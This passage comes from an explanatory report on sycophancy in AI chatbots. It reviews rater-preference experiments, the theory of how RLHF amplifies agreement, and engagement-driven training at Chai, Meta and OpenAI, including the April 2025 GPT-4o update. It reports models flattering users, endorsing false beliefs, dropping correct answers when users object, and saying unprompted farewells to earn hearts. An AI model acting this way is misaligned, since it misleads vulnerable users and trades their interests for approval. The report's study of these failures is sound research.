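| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make repairs | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given affirming advice. The affirming advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the difference.

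These ratings resemble a thumbs-up more closely than the preference datasets do. Each participant saw only one kind of advice, so they couldn't compare it with the other kind and notice what it left out. Ruth was in the same position when she liked the "fresh start" answer. But seeing two answers may not be enough to protect a rater, since Arena voters saw both and still favored agreement on invalid moral claims.

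The experiment with varied tone partly tested whether people simply disliked the harshness of the disapproving advice, because it included warm, human-sounding versions of both kinds of reply. Warmth made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to people's views of the dispute. It narrowed the gap on only one measure, trust in the adviser's integrity. Labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI didn't change its effect on people's views either, although they rated the same text higher when they thought a person had written it.

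Still, the researchers tested only affirming and disapproving replies, leaving out neutral ones because people tended to read them as mild approval. A reply that took no side but asked how the other person might describe the quarrel could have earned better ratings than disapproval did. In the live chats, no readers had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right, and the chatbot right to affirm them. The experiments show that people favor advice that takes their side, even when it leaves them less willing to make amends, but not that people would reject every form of frankness.

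### From raters to Ruth

Even if strangers reward agreement a little, it doesn't follow that emotionally invested users reward it a lot. Testing that would require ratings from people whose history with the model is known, and none of these sources identifies such people.

The public version of HH-RLHF doesn't show which worker made which choice. Some workers talked with Anthropic's models for much of the project, but they did so as a job, and the versions kept changing. Community Alignment links choices to individual raters, who completed a median of 26 conversations of two to four turns each, fewer than Ruth would have in her first month. The dataset records facts such as age and gender, but the task didn't give raters a continuing relationship with one model.

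Some people return to Chatbot Arena for months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a log of its votes that identifies each voter by a code based on their network address, and they found 24,508 codes active for at least a month. These voters have no history with one model, because the site chooses two models for each contest and hides their names until after the vote. The log also leaves out the text of the conversations, so it can't show whether frequent visitors reward flattery.

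Cheng and colleagues come closer in one respect, since the people in their live chats had a personal stake in the advice. The effects also remained after accounting for participants' earlier familiarity with AI. But familiarity with AI isn't attachment to a particular model, and each participant had only one session with a chatbot new to them.

Ruth's ratings might lean further towards agreement than a stranger's because the advice concerns her own life, she may not want to hear objections, and a rebuke from a confidant could hurt more than one from an unfamiliar program. But long experience might also make her more demanding. When Chen and colleagues compared votes over time on the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes among returning voters rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Those voters had grown used to better AI in general, without becoming attached to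 either model they were judging. Ruth might likewise learn to recognize empty reassurance, or she might come to depend on it, and the existing ratings don't show which is more common.

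## How does a slight preference for agreement grow in training?

Training can amplify raters' preferences or barely reflect them. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, a model trained on their choices may end up agreeing with such users much more than 60% of the time, or hardly more often than it did before training. Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines which happens.

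### From choices to rewards

A reward model has to run the Bradley-Terry formula backwards, from how often one answer wins to the difference in reward that would explain it:

r(agree) − r(correct) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer.

In an invented example, users in Ruth's position tell a model that their savings will last a year, although by the figures they have given, the money would last two months. The starting model agrees with them 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, 60% prefer agreement. For simplicity, the example assumes that all agreeing responses share one reward and all correcting responses share another. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap between the two rewards is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

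### How training multiplies the odds

For any one prompt, the RLHF objective of average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

As before, β is the optimization pressure. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. On this account, training only changes the probabilities of answers that the starting model could already give.

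In the example, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At pressure 1 they become 0.375, which means the model agrees about 27% of the time. At pressure 5 they are 0.25 × 1.5⁵, or about 1.9, and the model agrees about 65% of the time. It now sides with mistaken users more often than raters did. (The units of pressure depend on the scale of the rewards, so a 5 here isn't comparable with a setting in some company's training code.)

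The paper's central theorem covers the general case, in which every response can have its own reward:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

A is 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses and is positive when agreeing responses tend to have higher weights. At pressure 1, the agreeing responses in the example have a weight of 1.5 and the others have a weight of 1. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08, and Z is 1.1. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.073, which is the rise in agreement from 20% to 27%.

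Under weak pressure the condition becomes simple: agreement with false beliefs rises if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

A majority of raters preferring agreement isn't enough to meet that condition, because rewards follow the log-odds of winning, so a few answers that almost always lose can greatly lower the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 2%. Agreeing answers still win 54% of the time overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, so weak pressure would reduce agreement.

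Learning rewards from raters' choices also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices. If it fits badly, the learned rewards can favor correction even though raters lean towards agreement. The paper proves that the rewards will still favor agreement if the raters' lean is large enough compared with the formula's error. When all win rates are between 10% and 90%, the proof guarantees this for a gap of 0.405 if the average error is 2 percentage points, but not if it is 4.

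### When agreement barely moves, or falls

The factor 0.2 × 0.8 in the covariance is the product of the model's probabilities of agreeing and not agreeing. This product is largest when the starting model is equally likely to do either and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more consistent, so training hardly changes a model that already responds consistently. For example, a model that agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time has few agreeing responses for training to promote.

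The reward gap can also be misleading under strong pressure, because exponential weights favor extreme rewards. Suppose one correction in twenty is outstanding, both frank and kind, and gets a reward of 2, while ordinary corrections get 0 and agreeing answers get 0.405. Corrections average 0.1, so weak pressure increases agreement, but stronger pressure favors the outstanding corrections over all other answers.

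| Pressure | Agreement, starting at 20% | Agreement, starting at 1% | Agreement, starting at 20%, with a few outstanding corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2% | 13% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% | Under 0.1% |

The opposite reversal is also possible. Even if flattering answers scored badly on average, a few that scored very highly could raise agreement under strong training pressure.

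The second column also shows that confidence delays the growth of agreement without preventing it. The confidence also has to last after the user states her view, and a model that knows the right answer may still lose it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each model favored its own answer before any user objected. The user then replied "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option. The post-trained versions switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Three of the model families abandoned nearly all of the answers they had favored most strongly. Models like these would start with a high rate of agreement on such prompts, however well they knew the facts.

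### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues next checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, mostly from the quiz datasets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses by giving a model opposite instructions. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights, then scored the responses.

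Agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correcting responses therefore scored higher on most prompts, which fits the modest and uneven preference for agreement in the rater data. But some of the gap may reflect style, because asking a model to support the user also makes it sound more encouraging, and the team didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

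To test whether the gap predicts behavior, the team used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N acts like greater pressure, and the paper proves a similar covariance result for it. The model was a version of Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on the rest. The team had measured the gap on staged responses from a different model, so its predictive value wasn't limited to the model that produced those responses. A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistaken users more often than the fine-tuned version did, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause.

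### Does the gap come from raters?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A supportive answer may feel kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies. They conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models. Ruth's thumbs-up is always this kind of feedback. The larger margins among raters who wrote their own messages are consistent with this conjecture but don't prove it.

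Agreement can also grow when nobody involved prefers it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. For about half of its preference data, the developers had labelled a large model's answer as better than a much smaller model's, without asking any rater. When a user objected, OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% afterwards.

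The preferred answers in the data were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. But the large model itself gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this habit from answers that looked neutral. Its rate of giving way reached 35% when the team trained on the neutral-looking half of the data alone, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped that half's preferred and rejected labels.

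This doesn't contradict the covariance theorem, which holds for any reward, whatever its source. But it means a rise in agreement doesn't prove that raters like being agreed with. It also weakens a suggestion in Shapira and colleagues' paper that feedback from written rules or other models could avoid the problem. Such feedback avoids human bias, but the models involved can pass on their own biases.

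The effect of preference training also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues tested the same stages of OLMo 3 on mathematical and medical questions, with increasingly forceful objections. Preference training increased how often the model gave way by only 3.3 percentage points, from an already high 60.5%. All three teams found that Tülu 3, another open model, gave way less often after preference training than before it. The theory allows for a change in either direction, but none of the three teams measured the reward gaps needed to check whether it predicts the right one.

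### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap drives agreement up, a company could cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ, if the response agrees with a false belief

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses)

If the formula gives a negative number, λ is zero. In the savings example, the formula gives 0.405 at every level of pressure. With that value, agreeing and correcting responses earn the same reward, so agreement stays at 20%.

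The penalty is minimal in that, among models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Since every agreeing response loses the same amount of reward, training can still favor clearer or warmer answers among agreeing responses and among the others. But the penalty only stops agreement from growing, so it leaves the original 20% in place. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper offers a single one that holds agreement steady on average, which would be too harsh for some prompts and too lenient for others.

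To apply the penalty, a company needs a way to detect agreement and a set of training prompts in which it knows the user's belief is false. Without those prompts, the penalty would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran into this problem in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* when they trained a detector on a reward model's internal activity. Examples based only on opinions taught the detector to penalize all agreement, which would have included agreeing that the earth is round. They then added film reviews whose tone was already known, and counted a reply as sycophantic only if the user had misjudged the review and the model agreed with the user.

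They then tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems, measuring how much more positive a model's feedback was when the user said she liked a poem than when she said she disliked it. With best-of-N selection from up to 32 responses, the ordinary reward increased this difference and the penalized reward reduced it. In an earlier trial with another reward model, selection reduced the difference even without a penalty, so the reward gap doesn't always favor flattery. Their penalty was cruder than the minimal one, which Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tried in training.

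Ruth's conversation would be harder to handle. The claim that her savings will last a year is false, and a detector with access to the figures could catch a model that accepts it. But "you've earned a fresh start" endorses no false statement, so the penalty wouldn't apply. A model trained to avoid the penalty could learn to leave out awkward facts more often, because it is hard for a detector to distinguish a neutral answer from a selectively framed one.

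Cancelling the gap might not remove every incentive to flatter, either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look reliable and users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones, so answers close to a user's view are checked less. If the company advertises a high enough level of precision, this uneven checking alone makes flattery benefit the company, even if training never rewards agreement.

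### What a fixed preference leaves out

These results all treat raters' preferences as fixed. They also assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. The theory can take a long conversation as its prompt, so the formula could in principle include seven months of chats with Ruth. But it scores only the next response, and has no term for how that response affects Ruth's attachment to the model or her judgment of its answers next month.

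That matters when a company trains on feedback repeatedly. If preferences stay at 60%, a second round at pressure 1 raises agreement in the savings example from 27% to 36%, just as a single round at pressure 2 would. If users grow used to reassurance after the first round and 70% of them prefer it, the second round raises agreement to 47%. If they tire of reassurance and only 45% prefer it, agreement falls to about 23%.

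Carroll and colleagues model the kind of influence that could produce such shifts, but they don't estimate its size or direction for real users. For someone like Ruth, how much agreement grows depends on both the reward gap in today's feedback and how the model's answers change the feedback she gives later.

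## What happened when companies trained models on users' reactions?

Some companies have trained models on users' reactions, such as hearts, thumbs ratings and return visits, and a few have described how the models' behavior changed.

### An app that wanted people to keep talking

The makers of the companion app Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, openly pursued engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that the measure companies often most want to raise is retention, the share of users who come back. They fine-tuned an open model with 6 billion weights on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Then they trained a much smaller reward model on what users did after each reply.

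One version of the reward model predicted whether the user would keep writing, and another predicted whether she would accept the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one. The chatbot drafted four replies to every message and sent the one the reward model scored highest, so users' behavior affected which replies people saw but did not change the chatbot's weights. For thirty days, the team compared groups of new users whose chatbots used a reward model with a group whose chatbot had none.

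| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted whether people would keep writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in retention, so two measures of engagement can favor different replies. The app also asked users for a star rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. By contrast, a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

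Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether using the app left anyone better off. They planned to go further and repeatedly train the chatbot itself on its latest conversations, in what they called a "fly-wheel", and Meta later built a system like this.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta also tested hearts on users of its general assistant. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts predicted return visits better. They checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each had sent. When a user's first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

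This is weak evidence that a heart marks a good answer. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a ten-point difference is far outside the range of most people's use. People who already liked the chatbot may also have given more hearts and come back more often, regardless of what it told them.

Heart reactions were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing. Users tended to give them to encouraging messages, pleasant endings and factual answers that seemed correct, but rarely to refusals, even when the model was right to refuse.

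A heart also applies to a single answer, with no rejected answer for comparison. To test how much that matters, the team randomly discarded one answer from every pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness data and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a reward model trained on the full comparisons. The heart model also predicted the results of live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts across ten earlier chat models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts.

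Meta's live test used three versions of the chat model that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. Each version answered about a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness / safety / hearts | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
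| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 110 and 128. The smaller gain is much less certain than the larger one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and that interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them.

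Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the formula would predict that helpfulness raters prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest but real for a change that added 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

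Use of "bye" rose because people often give a heart as a conversation winds down. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts. Training then taught the chat model to say farewell whether or not the user was leaving. One response to a greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

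Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Emotionally invested users probably have many of these conversations. But Meta sorted the results by topic, not by how attached users were, so the extra hearts could have come from newcomers who enjoyed a cheerful reply.

### Tone, or something more?

Han and colleagues believe that training for heart reactions mainly changed the model's tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new responses as more positive, and the team noticed more cheerfulness and more exclamation marks. Response length barely changed. The heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the team expected that it could improve only tone or style.

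Some of their other results fit that description less well. Both heart-trained versions ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. Many such questions are filler ("How can I help you further?") that a user may be glad to lose, but others are useful. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user says she is unhappy, and both responses offer to listen. The baseline's response then asks what is on her mind, while the one that scores higher for hearts tells her that tough times are temporary and lists some resources.

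If Ruth hadn't happened to mention her savings, the model could have found out about them only by asking. A model that asks less and reassures more will give worse advice in such cases, even if everything it says is honest.

The lower helpfulness scores also suggest that more than tone changed, though the raters may simply have disliked the bubbly style. A reward model that can't recognize false answers doesn't reward accuracy, but it doesn't push a model towards falsehood either. Any reward for accuracy has to come from other signals, and in the aggressive version the weight on helpfulness had fallen from 70% of the total to 54%.

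The published tests show that the model's conduct changed as well as its tone. They don't show that it cared less about honesty or users' long-term good, and they don't compare how often the three versions would raise an unwelcome fact when using the same plain tone. Han and colleagues admit that reading samples and classifying sentiment can't capture finer changes, which they say are harder than usual to detect because users, not researchers, define what the signal rewards.

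As a remedy for the farewells, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. A goodbye would then earn credit only where a helpful assistant might say one. This should work for conspicuous tricks, but it would do less about the "fresh start" answer, because a helpfulness rater who missed the remark about the rent might also like it.

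### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI used a similar signal to train a model that reached far more people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

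The update had done well in testing, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. Engineers had made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and given these to some users in live tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

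A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy and did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, even though its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. Managers decided to rely on HH's good numbers despite some colleagues' unease.

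Vocal users objected as soon as HH came out. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model.

Users' reactions both helped create the problem and exposed it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, and unearned praise can be pleasant once. The people who complained had seen the praise in many answers and in other people's screenshots, so they described the model's overall manner, which the ratings didn't capture. But their complaints don't show what most users thought, since anyone who enjoyed the praise had little reason to protest.

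### How much did the thumbs contribute?

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account that followed, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

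That could happen even if the thumbs ratings favored agreement only slightly. Adding a signal reduces the influence of the others, as heart reactions did with helpfulness at Meta, and optimization can then amplify a small preference for agreement. But OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal or how strongly its thumbs ratings favored agreement, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

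Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from teams that examined HH, who found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This may be right, but OpenAI has said publicly only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that each change may have played a part. OpenAI also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the causes, engineers would have to train versions with and without each change, and the three named changes alone allow eight combinations.

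The thumbs signal was new in HH, so it also can't explain the flattery already present in the version that OpenAI went back to. Employees called that version GG, and it dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries this included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

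OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to passages the blogger ziyunli quotes from *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them.

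If that account is accurate, users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April, and the added thumbs ratings pushed it further in the same direction. Users may then have contributed more to the flattery than the thumbs ratings alone suggest. OpenAI's posts and the newspaper reports don't contain enough information to estimate how much.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies mostly concern how it decides whether to launch a model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let users opt in to early trials to give direct feedback, and publish the known limits of even small updates.

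These measures address the April 2025 failure quite directly, since the tone team had noticed the problem in time. But they depend on someone recognizing the fault. Extravagant praise for a cereal cafe is easy to spot, but a tester who knew nothing about Ruth would have more trouble spotting an answer that supports her warmly and leaves out the rent.

The company also said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" in training. That is a better target than a rating of one answer, because Ruth could withdraw her approval once the rent was due. But after months with a model, a user's satisfaction is partly a result of the model's influence, as Carroll and colleagues argued, and OpenAI didn't explain in its post how it would measure satisfaction.

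OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal. According to the Journal, GPT-4o's success had already led engineers to keep using such signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

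### Meta's second account

Meta has made the fullest disclosure since then. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. They measured its breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters, and its depth, meaning the amount of use among people who used them at all. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with the current one for seven days. Seven of the eight new versions tested raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

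The surprise is how little they let users' reactions steer the training directly. Their main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked responses by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or send written feedback. In the end they used only two of these, for continuing and for thumbs-up, and only to help pick good examples for the model to imitate. They judged such models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

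- People often skip the thumb when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs undervalues the question.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-nights. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can score well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
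- The mood of earlier turns affects the prediction too much. A warm conversation can raise the expected approval of whatever comes next.

The first two problems match what happened with hearts in a different product, where the model said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions, though a polite good-night is not sycophancy in the sense used here. The match makes it more likely that the cause is how people use reaction buttons rather than a quirk of one experiment. This also matters for Ruth, because when she is upset, the most caring response may be a question, and people tend not to reward questions.

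The last problem on the list could be serious for long relationships. After seven months of friendly talk, a reward model that relies on the conversation's mood might predict that Ruth would approve of almost any answer. Its scores would then give little guidance about which answer was better.

One version, V12, failed in the live test, where breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9%. It also used far more emoji. Yet on users' conversations, the reward model had scored V12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the share was only 43.7%. The team concluded that it had optimized too strongly for a reward model that was reliable only for familiar kinds of responses, and decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65% from then on.

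This is a sensible limit on optimization pressure, but V12 was caught because engagement dropped. A version that flattered people without lowering engagement would have passed. The main response measures that Nie and colleagues list include refusals, repetition, formatting and a preachy tone, but none covers agreement with a mistaken user. Over the 15 versions, preachy responses fell from about 25% to under 18%, and responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements. They probably are for someone who wants entertainment, but a reminder about two months' rent isn't positive, and some graders might call it preachy.

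In one smaller experiment, training on conversations with the latest version of the model raised depth by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with earlier versions, so the method works best when each model is trained on conversations with its immediate predecessor. In another, the team hid all emoji from the reward model, but the chat model's use of them still more than doubled in 120 training steps because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through the chat history, even when it isn't rewarded.

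### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has described its later use of reactions in much less detail. According to Fortune (2026), the company says that it considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now set warmth and enthusiasm themselves. Designers could have done this after reading complaints, without training on ratings. Letting each user choose the tone is also safer than making everyone's model warmer because some people asked for it.

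Legal proceedings may reveal more. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. In October eight states sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the complaints cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

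Those are allegations, and the public record of the April update supports them only in part. OpenAI launched a version that users returned to more often, despite its testers' objections, but withdrew it within days, with some damage to its reputation. Records of the launch decision could show how much weight OpenAI gave to the return rate.

### Return visits as a measure of benefit

Every one of these teams wanted users to like the product, and each had to decide what would count as evidence that they did.

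| | What users' reactions did | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Chose among four drafts | Longer conversations, users active on day 30 |
| Meta's assistant, 2025 | Added a reward for likely hearts | More hearts, with limited loss of helpfulness and safety |
| Meta's characters, 2024–25 | Helped choose examples to imitate | Breadth and depth of use over seven days |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Added a reward based on thumbs | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage |

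Meta's team checked its assistant most broadly. It tracked helpfulness and safety alongside the reaction it was trying to increase, so it could see what got worse as a result. OpenAI also ran other tests, but none for the fault that mattered. In the other two cases, engagement was the goal.

Most of these measures are tied to whether users return. Han and colleagues trusted heart reactions because users who gave them came back, and daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for the company, defended the practice to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

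For many uses, the return rate is a reasonable measure of quality. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets a wrong formula will probably go elsewhere. The return rate also covers every user, not only the few who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Return visits are weaker evidence of benefit when the model is a confidant. Ruth might return because the advice was good, because she is lonely, out of habit, or because the conversations have made her other relationships feel like more effort. The data would look the same in all four cases. And if a frank answer led her to spend the next evening talking the decision over with her sister instead, her absence would lower the daily return rate.

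The tests were also short. The tests of Meta's characters ran for seven days and Chai's retention test ran for thirty. Ruth has about two months' rent, so if she had been in either of them and quit her job on the first evening, the results would have been in before her money ran out.

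## Do users approve of what is good for them over time?

A seven-day test can't show whether people approve of what is good for them in the long run. Testing that requires a record of how people rated a conversation and some evidence of how it affected them later, and few datasets have both.

### Conversations that people came to regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowering" conversations, meaning ones that might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what people value or what they did afterwards, so the classifiers mostly rated the potential for these effects, from none to severe.

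| What the conversation might distort | How this most often came about | Thumbs-up rate when flagged for potential | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model validated what the user already thought | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The model passed judgment on someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic | Above average | Well below average |
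| Actions | The model wrote complete messages for the user to send | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Conversations in which the user seemed strongly attached to Claude were more likely to have this potential, and also more likely to contain signs that a distortion had happened.

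The thumbs-up rates come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

The last column of the table suggests when a rating is informative. Users who had acted against their values often knew it. They had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it and so saw no reason to complain. Some even told Claude that Claude had opened their eyes. A thumbs-down can warn a company about a harm only if the user has noticed the harm, connects it with the model's answer and is still there to give the rating.

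Ruth would probably discover a mistake about her savings when the rent came due, but she might never discover one about her manager. If the model agreed that her manager despised her, little in her daily life would force her to reconsider. The possible false beliefs in the study were more often about other people's thoughts and motives than about any other subject.

The method produces part of this contrast, though. The classifiers often identified regretted actions from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets following Claude's advice is unlikely to give it positive feedback. They missed anyone who regretted an action but never came back to say so. The figure for value judgments may also rest on few cases, since the classifiers found no clear instance of that kind among the 1.5 million conversations from December.

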